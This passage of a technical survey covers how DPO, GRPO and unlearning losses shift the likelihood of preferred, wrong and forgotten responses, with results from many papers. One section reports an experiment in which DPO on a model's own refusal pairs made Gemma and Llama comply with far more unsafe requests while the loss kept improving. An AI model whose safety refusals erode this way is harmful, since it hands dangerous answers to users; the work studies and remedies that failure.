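*DPO-Shift* shows even more clearly that a model can make preferred responses more likely without producing better ones. With $f$ at 0.95, the perplexity of the preferred test responses was 4.5, compared with 19.0 after DPO, a difference of about 1.4 nats per token. On MT-Bench, the same setting scored 6.444 against DPO's 6.513 for Llama 3-8B, and both methods scored 6.875 for Qwen 2-7B. DPO-Shift won direct comparisons when $f$ was close to 1, but the judge in those comparisons saw a reference answer and considered how close each response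 came to it, which favours a model that keeps the preferred responses likely.

SquaredPO showed no advantage over DPO after one epoch either. It scored 7.924 on MT-Bench and DPO scored 7.925, although DPO had lowered the likelihood of the preferred responses further. A difference in quality appeared only with longer training, when DPO's summaries deteriorated.

A fall in the likelihood of the preferred response therefore seems to be a useful warning of overtraining, but a weak guide to a model's quality after a short run. None of these comparisons measures how often a model still gives the kind of answer that raters rejected. MMLU-Pro and GSM8K test knowledge and arithmetic, and a model can do well on both while answering dangerous requests. Even a large fall in the likelihood of one recorded harmful answer does not show whether the model now refuses or gives the same instructions in other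 words.

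## Training on responses the model wrote itself

Developers often sample both responses of a preference pair from the model they are about to train. The model assigns such responses fairly high probability, so DPO doesn't have to lower the probability of text that is already very unlikely. But two samples from one model tend to be alike, and the gradients of similar responses overlap, so making the dispreferred response less likely can make the preferred one less likely too.

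### The case for the model's own responses

Ren and Sutherland attribute the advantage of training on the model's own responses to a weaker squeezing effect, because training against a response the model is already likely to write shifts less probability to its most likely response than training against an unlikely one. When both the preferred and dispreferred responses come from another source, the response that gains probability may resemble neither.

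Their remedy, SFT on both responses before DPO, gives outside data the same property, and it improved the model's answers after DPO. It made the dispreferred responses considerably more likely and had about the same effect on the preferred ones as ordinary SFT. It does not change the wording of the responses, so it should not make the two responses in a pair more alike.

Tajwar and colleagues made an early case for on-policy data in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024). They compared supervised learning, on-policy reinforcement learning and contrastive losses on small illustrative problems and full language models. They call both on-policy sampling and training against bad responses "mode-seeking", because both concentrate probability on some of the good responses instead of covering all of them. According to *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought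 Reasoning Models* (2025), Tajwar and colleagues found that training against bad responses raises the probability of high-reward responses faster than supervised learning does.

*More is Less* (2025) also found that safety training with DPO produced the safest models when the model being trained wrote both responses and a reward model chose the better one. Using a stronger model's responses as the preferred ones gave the worst results.

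The advantage varies by model. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) reports that on-policy pairs were three times as effective as a fixed dataset for Llama-3 but only 0.4 times as effective for Zephyr. The paper attributes the difference to alignment having two stages, with models benefiting most from diverse responses in the first and from high-quality ones in the second.

These comparisons concern the quality or safety of answers, and the results for likelihoods are less favourable. When Yan and colleagues trained Baichuan2-33B on pairs of its own solutions, they avoided the drastic fall in likelihood that occurred with dispreferred solutions from Qwen, but the training did little to separate the likelihoods of the preferred and dispreferred responses.

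### Refusal training that made models comply

Razin and colleagues showed that training on pairs of a model's own responses can fail badly. They tried to make Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refused most unsafe requests, refuse more of them. Developers face the same situation whenever they align a model in several rounds.

The prompts came from SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of unsafe requests. If a judge model labelled only one of a prompt's two sampled responses as a refusal, the refusal became the preferred response. Otherwise PairRM, a reward model, picked the preferred response. The researchers ran DPO on 85% of the prompts and kept the rest for testing.

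| Model | Refusal rate before DPO | Refusal rate after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B-IT | 80.5% | 54.8% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 74.4% | 33.4% |

These rates are for the training prompts, and the rates for the test prompts dropped by similar amounts. Llama complied with about a quarter of the unsafe training prompts before DPO and two-thirds afterwards. The researchers made no attempt to keep the models helpful, a goal that often reduces refusals in safety training. PairRM might have favoured the more accommodating of two refusals, but choosing between them at random gave similar results.

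The drop occurred because both responses were refusals for over 70% of the prompts. If every response had been a refusal with probability 0.744, independently of the prompt, only 55% of Llama's pairs would have contained two refusals. Llama must therefore have almost always refused some prompts and rarely refused others.

That leaves few pairs that contrast a refusal with a harmful answer. If 74.4% of Llama's sampled responses were refusals, the same as its measured rate, and at least 70% of the pairs contained two refusals, then at most 9% contained one refusal and one harmful answer, and 21% to 26% contained two harmful answers. DPO would then have compared two responses of the same kind in at least nine pairs out of ten.

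When both responses are refusals, DPO trains the model to make the dispreferred one less likely. The preferred refusal is so similar that it becomes less likely too, and harmful answers gain probability, much as "Yes" did in the single-token runs with "No" and "Never". Razin and colleagues give examples of prompts for which the model produced two refusals before training but complied afterwards.

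Refusal rates dropped when the models were trained only on the pairs with two refusals, and also when they were trained only on the pairs with two harmful answers. The second result is less surprising, since those pairs contain no refusals for training to make more likely.

The responses were on-policy only at the start of training. The researchers sampled them once, so harmful answers that became more likely later did not enter the data, and DPO had no examples it could use to make them less likely again.

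### Filtering, an SFT term and outside responses

Razin and colleagues compared three remedies: keeping only the 5% of pairs that were least alike by length-normalized CHES score, adding an SFT term for the preferred response, and replacing the sampled pairs with SORRY-Bench's "gold" responses. A varied set of models had written the gold responses, and people had labelled them.

Filtering, the SFT term and the gold responses all prevented the drop in refusal rates. Filtering raised the rates more than the SFT term did. With the gold responses, the preferred responses became more likely during training, so likelihood displacement did not occur.

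When both responses in a pair are harmful, the SFT term still trains the model to imitate the preferred one. By the estimate above, this applies to more than a fifth of Llama's pairs in this dataset.

The filter works because pairs with one refusal and one harmful answer tend to have low scores. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs gave similar results, but keeping more made refusal rates fall again. This roughly fits the estimate that at most 9% of Llama's pairs had a clear contrast, since a looser filter has to include pairs whose two responses are the same kind. The judge's labels already identify the contrasting pairs, so a developer could select them without computing embeddings. A similarity score would be more useful for open-ended data without such labels. On that kind of data, however, Pang and colleagues found that CHES filtering produced worse models than plain DPO.

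The success of the gold responses seems to conflict with *More is Less*, in which responses from other models made safety worse. The two results are compatible if a good pair needs both a clear contrast between its responses and wording that the model is likely to produce. The gold pairs may have had enough contrast to make up for less likely wording, while the self-written pairs in *More is Less* may have differed more in safety than Razin and colleagues' pairs did. Neither study tests this explanation directly.

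### What the refusal experiment implies for production models

The experiment shows that a standard recipe with mostly correct labels can undo part of a model's earlier safety training. The loss improves while the refusal rate falls, so the problem can't be detected from the loss alone.

It does not show how often this happens in production. SORRY-Bench has only a few hundred basic prompts, so 5% of the pairs is around twenty. Production datasets have many thousands of pairs on many subjects, and most of the change in a response's probability comes from other pairs' gradients. Those gradients could strengthen refusals or weaken them further. Developers also test for refusals between training rounds and would probably notice a drop of 41 percentage points. A smaller drop, or one confined to a rare kind of request, would be easier to overlook.

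Developers can also build contrast into on-policy data. The Bilibili team paired refusals that its model wrote under a special instruction with the model's ordinary answers. Both responses were close to the model's own wording, but they differed in whether they refused the request.

### How GRPO uses right and wrong answers

Reinforcement learning methods go further and sample new responses throughout training. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced for mathematical reasoning, samples a group of answers to each question and has a program check them. A right answer usually gets a reward $r_i$ of 1 and a wrong one 0. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation:

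$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

If two of eight answers are right, each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. If seven are right, the advantages are 0.38 and −2.65, so a rare mistake gets a strong penalty. If all eight are right or all are wrong, the group has no effect. Every token gets its answer's advantage, and the update makes tokens with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. Clipping limits how much any one batch changes the probabilities.

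In the first example, the two right answers have the same total weight as the six wrong ones, 3.46. The totals always match, just as DPO gives its two responses equal weight. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (Deng, Ren and colleagues, 2025) proves that GRPO with such rewards amounts to preference optimization between the group of right answers and the group of wrong ones. GRPO can therefore have the same problem as DPO.

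### Right answers that barely gain

Deng and colleagues call the problem lazy likelihood displacement. It occurs when training makes right answers less likely or increases their likelihood only marginally.

They tested for it with two small Qwen models on competition problems from the MATH dataset and a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on problems from the AIME competition. They sampled eight answers to each question and kept the questions with both right and wrong answers. For each question, they made a single GRPO update to the original model, so that other questions had no influence, and measured the average change in the log-likelihood of the right answers.

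Some right answers became less likely, including those for a substantial share of the DeepSeek model's questions, and many others became only slightly more likely. When the researchers repeated the updates without penalizing wrong answers, the likelihood of the right answers rose much more, often several times as much. But for some of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's questions, it rose less without the penalties, so penalizing wrong answers can also make right ones more likely.

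The right answers gained the least likelihood when the wrong ones were nearly right. One question was how many odd primes there are below 30. The wrong answer lists the primes correctly but stops its list of odd numbers at 27, so it misses 29 and gives eight instead of nine. GRPO penalizes every token of this answer equally, including the correct list of primes that the right answer also contains. In another case, the wrong answer had the right result in the wrong format.

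Their remedy, NTHR, reduces the penalty on tokens that hold the right answers back. For the $l$-th token of a wrong answer, Deng and colleagues add up the two-factor products from the theory behind CHES over every token $k$ of every right answer $i$:

$$s_l = \sum_{i}\sum_{k} \alpha^-_{i,kl}\,\big(h^+_{i,k}\cdot h^-_l\big)$$

This score, the negative token hidden reward, gives the method its name. To set the threshold, the researchers measure how strongly, on average, each right answer's tokens support the right answers in the group, and take the lowest of these averages. Tokens in wrong answers that score above the threshold keep only a fraction of their penalty, or none. In the example about primes, the high-scoring tokens included "odd", "prime" and "intersection".

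In the single-update test, removing the penalty from these tokens made the likelihood of the right answers rise more on every question. Removing it from the same number of random tokens helped only modestly. The table shows average results on five mathematics benchmarks after full training runs on MATH problems.

| Model | Before training | GRPO | GRPO with NTHR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Ins | 9.46 | 11.72 | 12.66 |
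| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Ins | 23.06 | 26.96 | 28.48 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 19.10 | 41.14 | 41.94 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 31.36 | 33.88 | 36.30 |

The benchmark gains are weaker evidence than the likelihoods. The largest gain, for Qwen2.5-3B, depends on the AMC benchmark, where the score rose from 35.0 to 47.5, a difference of five problems out of 40. The same model's scores fell slightly on two of the other benchmarks.

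Removing all penalties on wrong answers lowered Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average from 41.14 to 39.84. That difference is small too, but it suggests that a model doesn't necessarily get better when the likelihood of right answers grows faster.

### Collapse in search agents

The same problem may be much worse in agents that use tools. In *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters to answer questions with a search engine. Each model writes a query, reads the results, and then searches again or answers. With ordinary GRPO, all four models collapsed within 300 steps, and their rewards dropped to zero.

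In the run they examined most closely, the collapse had three phases:

1. At first, rewards rose while the likelihood of right responses stayed about the same.
2. From about step 60 to step 120, that likelihood fell slowly, although rewards were still rising and the gradients kept a normal size.
3. After about step 120, the likelihood dropped sharply, the gradients grew out of control and training failed.

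Tests of single updates on individual questions had similar results. Between steps 120 and 140, one update made the right responses less likely for more than half of the questions.

Deng, Li and colleagues identify two features of search that make the problem worse. First, wrong responses often begin with good queries. By step 140, the first search in about 60% of wrong responses retrieved the same documents as the first search in a correct response, but GRPO still penalized those queries because the final answers were wrong. Second, search results are text the model did not write, and the model's own tokens become less likely after such text, increasingly so with each round of searching. Even freshly sampled responses can therefore contain the unlikely tokens that on-policy training is supposed to avoid.

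The models also became less certain of their next token as they approached collapse, whereas the model in Ren and Sutherland's DPO runs became more certain of its most likely token. Both results are consistent with the softmax calculation, because repeatedly training against likely tokens, such as those in a good first query, could flatten the distribution.

Their remedy, LLDS, penalizes updates that make parts of a response less likely when the response's reward is at least the group's average. If the total log-likelihood of a query or answer in such a response falls, the penalty applies only to the tokens that became less likely. A penalty weight of 0.01 delayed the collapse of the 3B instruction-tuned model from about step 200 to step 220, and a weight of 0.2 prevented it.

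| Model | GRPO, best version before collapse | GRPO with LLDS |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, base | 0.312 | 0.360 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, instruction-tuned | 0.336 | 0.441 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | 0.350 | 0.480 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, instruction-tuned | 0.396 | 0.483 |

Each score is the share of answers that were exactly correct, averaged over seven question-answering datasets. The 3B base model gained less because it tended to search only once. A version of LLDS with a weaker penalty on the final answer encouraged more searching and raised the model's score to 0.440.

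Earlier researchers blamed the collapse on differences between the software that generates responses and the software that trains on them, or on wrong responses with very low likelihoods. The order of events supports the newer explanation that falling likelihoods cause the collapse, since the likelihood of right responses began to fall about 60 steps before the gradients grew. The success of LLDS does not prove this explanation, because a penalty on harmful changes could stabilize training for other reasons. Even if the fall in likelihood does not cause the collapse, it is a useful early warning.

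### Training on wrong answers alone

Although penalties on wrong answers can do a lot of damage, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) found in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* that training with only those penalties can work well. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 MATH problems with eight sampled answers per problem, using only the right answers in one run and only the wrong ones in another.

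They measured pass@k, the percentage of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled answers is right. Pass@1 is the average chance that a single answer is right, and pass@256 shows how many problems the model can solve when given many attempts.

| Training | MATH, pass@1 | MATH, pass@256 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Right answers only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
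| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| Both, with right answers at a tenth of the weight | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

Training on wrong answers alone reduced the share of wrong answers on MATH from 36.8% to 24.3%, almost as much as GRPO did. Unlike GRPO, it did not reduce the number of MATH problems that the model could solve in 256 attempts (pass@256). The pass@256 differences on AIME 2025 are less reliable because that test has only 30 problems, so each one is worth 3.3 points.

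Zhu and colleagues' definitions of the two objectives imply something that they do not emphasize. Let $P$ be the total probability of all right answers to a question. Training on right answers maximizes $P$. Training on wrong answers minimizes their total probability, which is $1 - P$. These are the same goal, and the two losses have identical gradients:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{right}} = -P, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{wrong}} = 1 - P$$

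With unlimited samples, the two methods would take the same steps. They differ in practice because eight answers give only a noisy estimate of the gradient, and the noise depends on which answers enter the calculation.

If a model always answers a question correctly and uses two wordings equally often, training on right answers raises the probability of whichever wording is sampled first. With one sample and a step of size 1, that probability rises from 0.50 to 0.73, so the same wording is more likely to be sampled again. The model gradually settles on one wording without becoming more accurate. Training on wrong answers has no effect here because there are none. This fits the measurements, in which training on right answers quickly made the model's output less varied, while training on wrong answers left it almost as varied as before.

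Tomihari (2026), in *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, gives another reason for the loss of variety. Hidden embeddings for different texts point in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.61 in Pythia-2.8B and 0.66 in Qwen2.5-3B. An update to the last layer that makes a token more likely in one context therefore tends to make it more likely in other contexts too.

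The situation is reversed for a question that the model always gets wrong. If it has two equally likely wrong answers, training against one raises the other's probability to 0.73. The model will probably give that other answer next, and training against it makes the first more likely again. The model keeps switching between mistakes because none of its samples contain the right answer. Training on right answers has no effect until the model happens to produce one, but then it directly makes that answer more likely.

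Training on wrong answers should therefore work best when the model already gives right answers a reasonable probability. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) reports this pattern. Training on right answers and training on wrong answers were about equally effective where the model was already strong, but training on right answers was more robust where it lacked expertise. By contrast, *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) reports that training on only right or only wrong answers harms reasoning. On Qwen2.5-7B-MATH, training on wrong answers only matched the pass@32 of DAPO, a variant of GRPO. The paper concludes that Zhu and colleagues' finding holds only for certain models.

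Fresh sampling also limits the squeezing effect. The model produces a wrong answer with a probability of 0.01 about once in a hundred attempts, so training rarely penalizes it, and stops once it no longer appears. A fixed preference dataset contains the same dispreferred response in every epoch, however unlikely it has become. With fresh sampling, a different wrong answer that gains probability will also soon appear in the samples and be penalized. DPO on a fixed dataset lacks this correction, which is how harmful answers could spread unnoticed in the refusal experiment.

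### When only the failures are certain

Training on wrong answers is especially attractive when a check can detect failures but cannot confirm success. For example, a program that fails a test is wrong, but one that passes a few tests may still be wrong. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2026) found that when Qwen3-4B wrote programs for TACO, a set of programming problems, 64.5% of those that passed the public tests were wrong, and GRPO would have rewarded them.

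The method, NOPO, trains only on the failed responses, lowering their probability. It uses a loss from unlearning research, with a penalty that weakens as a response becomes less likely. It multiplies this penalty by the share of responses in the group that passed. If four of sixteen programs pass, each failure gets a quarter of the full penalty. If none pass, the group has no effect, which avoids the switching between mistakes described above.

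The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B on CodeContests, another set of programming problems. In the weighted method, Zhu and colleagues gave right answers a smaller weight.

| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@16 | Pass@512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.04 | 41.18 | 51.05 |
| GRPO | 37.23 | 43.75 | 48.54 |
| Weighted method | 22.39 | 47.63 | 63.60 |
| NOPO | 26.87 | 50.47 | 66.95 |

On CodeContests, NOPO greatly increased the number of problems that the model could solve in 512 attempts, but it hardly reduced the share of wrong programs, which fell from 75.0% to 73.1%. On a second benchmark, LiveCodeBench, that share rose slightly, from 74.0% to 74.7%. GRPO reduced the share on CodeContests to 62.8%, even though some of the programs it rewarded were wrong. Much of the probability that NOPO removed from failed programs evidently went to other wrong programs. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a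 model can learn from failures what to avoid, but not where the removed probability should go.

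## Unlearning by training against unwanted responses

The goal of unlearning is to make unwanted responses less likely, whereas in preference training this is only one way to lower the loss. Developers may want a trained model to stop reproducing a private person's details, a copyrighted book or instructions for a weapon. Retraining the model from scratch without that material usually costs too much, so they fine-tune the model they have.

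Unlearning methods use two sets of examples. The forget set holds the outputs that should become unlikely, and the retain set holds examples on which the model's behaviour should stay the same. Ideally, the model then behaves as if it had been trained on the retain set alone. A model trained that way would still give the forgotten answers some probability, because it could guess them, so a lower likelihood is not always better.

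### Measuring forgetting with invented authors

In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) built a benchmark in which they know exactly what a model has to forget. They had GPT-4 write profiles of 200 invented authors, with 20 questions and answers about each, and fine-tuned models on all 4,000 pairs. The models then have to forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors (1%, 5% or 10% of the data). No real text describes these authors, so a second model trained without the ones to be forgotten provides a standard for perfect forgetting.

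To test for knowledge and not just wording, GPT-4 also wrote a paraphrase $\tilde a$ of each right answer and five wrong answers $\hat a_i$ with the same sentence structure. If an author writes historical fiction, for example, a wrong answer might say romance. The truth ratio compares their probabilities, averaged per token:

$$R = \frac{\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} P(\hat a_i \mid q)^{1/|\hat a_i|}}{P(\tilde a \mid q)^{1/|\tilde a|}}$$

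A model that knows the answer has a low truth ratio. Forget quality is the p-value of a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test comparing the truth ratios of the unlearned and retrained models on the forget set. The test measures the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. A p-value near 1 means the test detects no difference between the models, and researchers usually count anything above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting.

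The p-value also depends on the number of questions. If the largest gap is 0.2, forget quality is about 0.4 with the 40 questions of the 1% task but about 0.00001 with 300 questions, the most that researchers usually sample for the 10% task. Forgetting more authors therefore looks harder partly because the test is stricter.

Model utility measures what the model has kept. It combines the probability of the right answer, the overlap between the model's answer and the right one (ROUGE-L), and a rescaled truth ratio. Maini and colleagues compute all three on questions about the retained authors, real authors and general facts, then take the harmonic mean of the nine numbers. A single low score reduces the harmonic mean much more than the ordinary average. If eight of the numbers are 0.8 and one is 0.05, the harmonic mean is 0.30 and the ordinary average is 0.72.

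### Why gradient ascent collapses

The simplest unlearning method reverses ordinary training. Gradient ascent takes steps that increase the prediction loss on the forget set, which amounts to minimizing

$$\mathcal{L}_{\rm GA} = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

The derivative of this loss with respect to the response's log-likelihood is 1, no matter how unlikely the response already is. The loss has no minimum, so it keeps pushing the log-likelihood down for as long as training continues.

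As a single token becomes less likely, the push on its score grows. The push is proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is the token's probability, and $1-p$ rises from 0.1 to 0.99 as $p$ falls from 0.9 to 0.01. The squeezing effect is also strongest when the token is this unlikely. The 2025 paper *Stable Forgetting* finds the same instability inside the network, where gradient ascent can make the weights and gradients in a transformer's feedforward blocks grow uncontrollably.

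Maini and colleagues tested gradient ascent and three related methods on TOFU, using Llama-2-7B and Phi-1.5. None of the methods reached a forget quality of 0.05 on the 1% task, even after ten epochs. On the larger tasks, the models that forgot best became unusable, and some began to produce gibberish after two epochs. One model ended its answer about an author's future plans with "running running running".

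### Deriving NPO from DPO

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, proposed a loss whose push fades. A forget example resembles a preference pair with only a dispreferred response. Write $\Delta$ for the change in that response's log-likelihood since the reference model. Dropping the preferred term from the DPO loss and multiplying by $2/\beta$ gives negative preference optimization (NPO):

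$$\mathcal{L}_{\rm NPO} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\log\sigma(-\beta\Delta) = \frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1+\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\rm ref}(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

Its gradient is the gradient ascent gradient times a weight:

$$\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\rm NPO} = W\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x), \qquad W = 2\,\sigma(\beta\Delta)$$

When β is 0.1, the weight is 1 at the start, where $\Delta$ is zero. It drops to $2/(1+e)$, about 0.54, after a fall of 10 nats, and to $2/(1+e^5)$, about 0.013, after a fall of 50 nats.

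With a smaller β, the weight fades more slowly. After the log-probability falls by 50 nats, the weight is 0.76 when β is 0.01 and 0.98 when β is 0.001. As β goes to zero, $\sigma(\beta\Delta)$ approaches one half for any fixed $\Delta$, so the weight approaches 1 and NPO becomes gradient ascent.

NPO uses no preferred response, which removes the ambiguity of DPO. A small plain gradient step on one forget example changes its log-likelihood by about $-\eta W\|g\|^2$, where $g$ is the gradient of that log-likelihood, so the log-likelihood always falls. But NPO does not specify which response should replace the forgotten one. In the endpoint probing described earlier, its updates favoured whatever answers the model eventually gave.

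NPO's weight depends on the total fall in a response's log-probability, so it fades after a smaller fall per token when the response is longer. A fall of 50 nats is 2.5 nats per token for a 20-token answer but 0.25 for a 200-token passage. A typical token in the passage therefore still has 78% of its original probability when the weight is close to zero.

### How much slower NPO diverges

Suppose each gradient ascent step lowers a response's log-likelihood by 1 nat, and each NPO step, with β = 0.1, lowers it by $W$ nats.

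| Steps | Fall under gradient ascent | Fall under NPO |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 nats | 8 nats |
| 100 | 100 nats | 29 nats |
| 1,000 | 1,000 nats | 53 nats |
| 10,000 | 10,000 nats | 76 nats |

Under NPO, each tenfold increase in steps eventually adds only about 23 nats. Zhang and colleagues prove a similar result for logistic regression, where the distance from the starting model grows linearly with the number of steps under gradient ascent but only logarithmically under NPO, so NPO slows the divergence without stopping it. The proof assumes that inputs in the forget set are nearly perpendicular, which is unlikely to hold for real questions about authors.

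They then trained Llama-2-7B-chat on TOFU for ten epochs. On the 1% task, gradient ascent reached its best forget quality at the sixth gradient step, then fell sharply, while NPO's forget quality rose and then held steady. On the 5% task, only the NPO variants exceeded a forget quality of 0.05. On the 10% task, only NPO with a retain loss did so while keeping most of the model's utility.

*Distribution Preference Optimization* (Qin, Wu and colleagues, 2025) later repeated the comparison. Each cell gives forget quality and then model utility, averaged over five seeds. The retain loss is the ordinary SFT loss on retain examples.

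| Method | Forget 1% | Forget 5% | Forget 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.001 / 0.62 | $3\times10^{-16}$ / – | $2\times10^{-19}$ / 0.62 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.57 / 0.55 | 0.05 / 0.02 | $8\times10^{-6}$ / 0 |
| Gradient ascent, retain loss | 0.40 / 0.53 | 0.04 / 0.43 | $3\times10^{-6}$ / 0.48 |
| NPO | 0.71 / 0.56 | 0.54 / 0.15 | 0.10 / 0.07 |
| NPO, retain loss | 0.71 / 0.58 | 0.74 / 0.53 | 0.45 / 0.55 |
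| DPO with refusals, retain loss | 0.27 / 0.58 | $10^{-4}$ / 0.02 | $5\times10^{-7}$ / 0.05 |

NPO makes the model forget far better than gradient ascent does, but on its own it still destroys most of the model's abilities on the larger tasks. The figures also come from the epoch with the best forget quality. A developer could not pick that epoch, because computing forget quality requires a retrained model, which unlearning is meant to make unnecessary.

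Zhang and colleagues used NPO to forget many more authors by giving the retain loss enough weight. With a weight of 5, NPO exceeded a forget quality of 0.05 and a utility of 0.55 when forgetting half of the authors. It also exceeded both thresholds when forgetting 90% of them, with a weight of 12.

### "I don't know" as the preferred response

Developers can instead keep DPO's preferred term by pairing each answer the model should forget with a refusal such as "I don't know" and training on the pairs with standard DPO. Maini and colleagues found DPO unstable for this and switched to SFT on the refusals. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, models trained with either method often claimed not to know common facts as well.

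One reason DPO forgets poorly is that making the refusal more likely can widen the margin by itself. If the refusal starts with a log-likelihood of −30 nats, it can add 30 nats to the margin. With β at 0.1, that cuts the pair's weight to about a tenth of its starting value before the forget answer becomes any less likely. The refusal is also the same for every question, and models represent different prompts similarly, so training a model to refuse one question tends to make it refuse others.

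A retrained model would guess rather than refuse, and NPO with a retain loss comes closer to this by giving fluent wrong answers in the usual format. Whether that is preferable depends on the purpose. A refusal may be enough if the aim is only to stop a model revealing something, and when the question is about a real person, a refusal may be better than an invented biography.

### Why unlearning damages what should stay

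The first-order formulas for a preference pair also describe unlearning, with the retain example in the place of the preferred response. Let $g_f$ and $g_r$ be the gradients of the forget and retain log-likelihoods, and $\lambda$ the weight of the retain loss. One step changes the two log-likelihoods by roughly

$$\delta_r \approx \eta\left(\lambda\|g_r\|^2 - W\,g_f\cdot g_r\right), \qquad \delta_f \approx \eta\left(\lambda\,g_f\cdot g_r - W\|g_f\|^2\right)$$

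Without a retain loss, training that makes the forget example less likely also makes the retain example less likely when the inner product is positive. Adding a retain loss corrects this, but it also makes the forget example more likely again.

With NPO, that pull eventually stops the forget example's log-probability from falling. If the gradients have equal norms and λ is 1, this happens once $W$ has shrunk to the cosine between them. With β at 0.1, the log-probability stops falling after a drop of 29 nats if the cosine is 0.1, 11 if it is 0.5 and 4 if it is 0.8. Under the same assumptions, gradient ascent keeps lowering the log-probability, because its weight stays at 1. Real gradients change during training, and those of well-learned retain examples can be small, so these figures only illustrate a tendency.

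On the 10% task, Zhang and colleagues found that raising the retain weight from 0 to 2 improved both forget quality and utility, but raising it further to 5 made forget quality worse. They suspect that a moderate retain loss preserves the sentence patterns that a retrained model would also use, while NPO removes the facts.

The inner product also predicts which knowledge degrades most. When Maini and colleagues used gradient ascent with a retain loss on the 5% task, answers about retained fictitious authors deteriorated most, answers about real authors less, and answers about general facts hardly at all. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) measured distances between a model's internal representations and also found that the retain examples nearest the forget set lost the most ROUGE-L. Its method therefore samples those examples more often in the retain loss.

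The mechanism also appears in linear regression, where gradient ascent on one deleted example moves the weights only along that example's input vector. The prediction for another input therefore changes in proportion to the inner product of the two inputs. *Forgetting Has Neighbors* (2026) derives the resulting damage exactly and finds it concentrated near the deleted example.

Sometimes no choice of weights can avoid the damage. *How Hard Can It Be?* (2026) proves that if each step must achieve a given amount of forgetting, every possible step hurts the retain set once the inner product exceeds a threshold. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) measured cosines of 0.990 and 0.999 between forget and retain gradients in image classifiers. At 0.99, the range of weight ratios that avoids both kinds of failure is about 2% wide. Those classifiers had not yet "grokked" (reached the late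 stage of training at which some networks suddenly generalize), and the cosines in language models may be quite different.

### Forgetting only selected tokens

Much of the overlap comes from words that nobody wants the model to forget. For example, in an answer about an author's birthplace, only the city is private. In *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten*, Zhou, Zytko and colleagues (2025) separated unwanted words from general ones either by asking ChatGPT or by masking each word in turn and having DistilBERT, a small language model, guess it. Words that DistilBERT guessed correctly counted as general.

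In these experiments, ordinary NPO lowered model utility from 0.76 to 0.11 on the 5% task. Restricting NPO to the unwanted words still reduced utility by 74%. The loss no longer included the general words, but they became less likely anyway because the model uses the same parameters for both.

Zhou and colleagues therefore added an SFT term for the general words and replaced NPO's log-probabilities with raw scores. A token's probability can fall because its own score falls or because other scores rise, and the new loss rewards only a fall in the token's own score. In the earlier four-token example, lowering D's score by 0.99 without changing the other scores would raise A's probability only to 0.906, instead of 0.957, and leave B's at 0.070.

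Their method, TPO, kept 70% of utility on the 10% task and had the best forget quality in the comparison. Forgetting was less complete on MUSE, a benchmark that uses news articles and books. With a retain loss, the model's knowledge score on the news articles it should have forgotten fell only from 63.7 to 54.7, while a retrained model scored 31.7.

Yüce, Nikolaou and Flammarion (2026), in *Learning What to Forget*, identify the relevant tokens during training. Their method, ATWU, gives each token a weight between 0 and 1, computed from its hidden embedding. A token should get a high weight if the model can forget it without raising the retain loss. Training alternates between updating the model and updating the token weights.

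The basic forget loss for a token with probability $p$ is $p^\beta\log p$, which is lowest at $p=e^{-1/\beta}$. With $\beta=0.2$, the loss therefore stops lowering the token's probability once it reaches 0.0067. NPO's loss keeps lowering the probability, but more and more weakly.

A test on Llama-3.2-1B measured the benefits of choosing tokens and of a fading push separately. The score below is the improvement in forgetting minus the damage to retained answers.

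| Tokens to forget | Plain gradient ascent | Loss with a fading push |
|---|---|---|
| All tokens | – | 41.5 |
| Correctly labelled tokens | 39.5 | 86.2 |

Even perfect labels could not rescue gradient ascent, and a fading push was not enough without them.

### Preferring one distribution to another

DiPO, the method that Qin and colleagues proposed, restores the preferred half of the loss without needing a preferred response. At each position, it takes the model's scores $z$ and builds a vector $m$ that keeps the highest scores, such as the top 5%, and sets the rest to zero. It then forms two distributions over the next token:

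$$\pi_{\rm forget} = \mathrm{softmax}(z-\alpha m), \qquad \pi_{\rm remember} = \mathrm{softmax}(z+\alpha m)$$

The loss moves the model towards the first and away from the second on the forget set, and does the reverse on the retain set.

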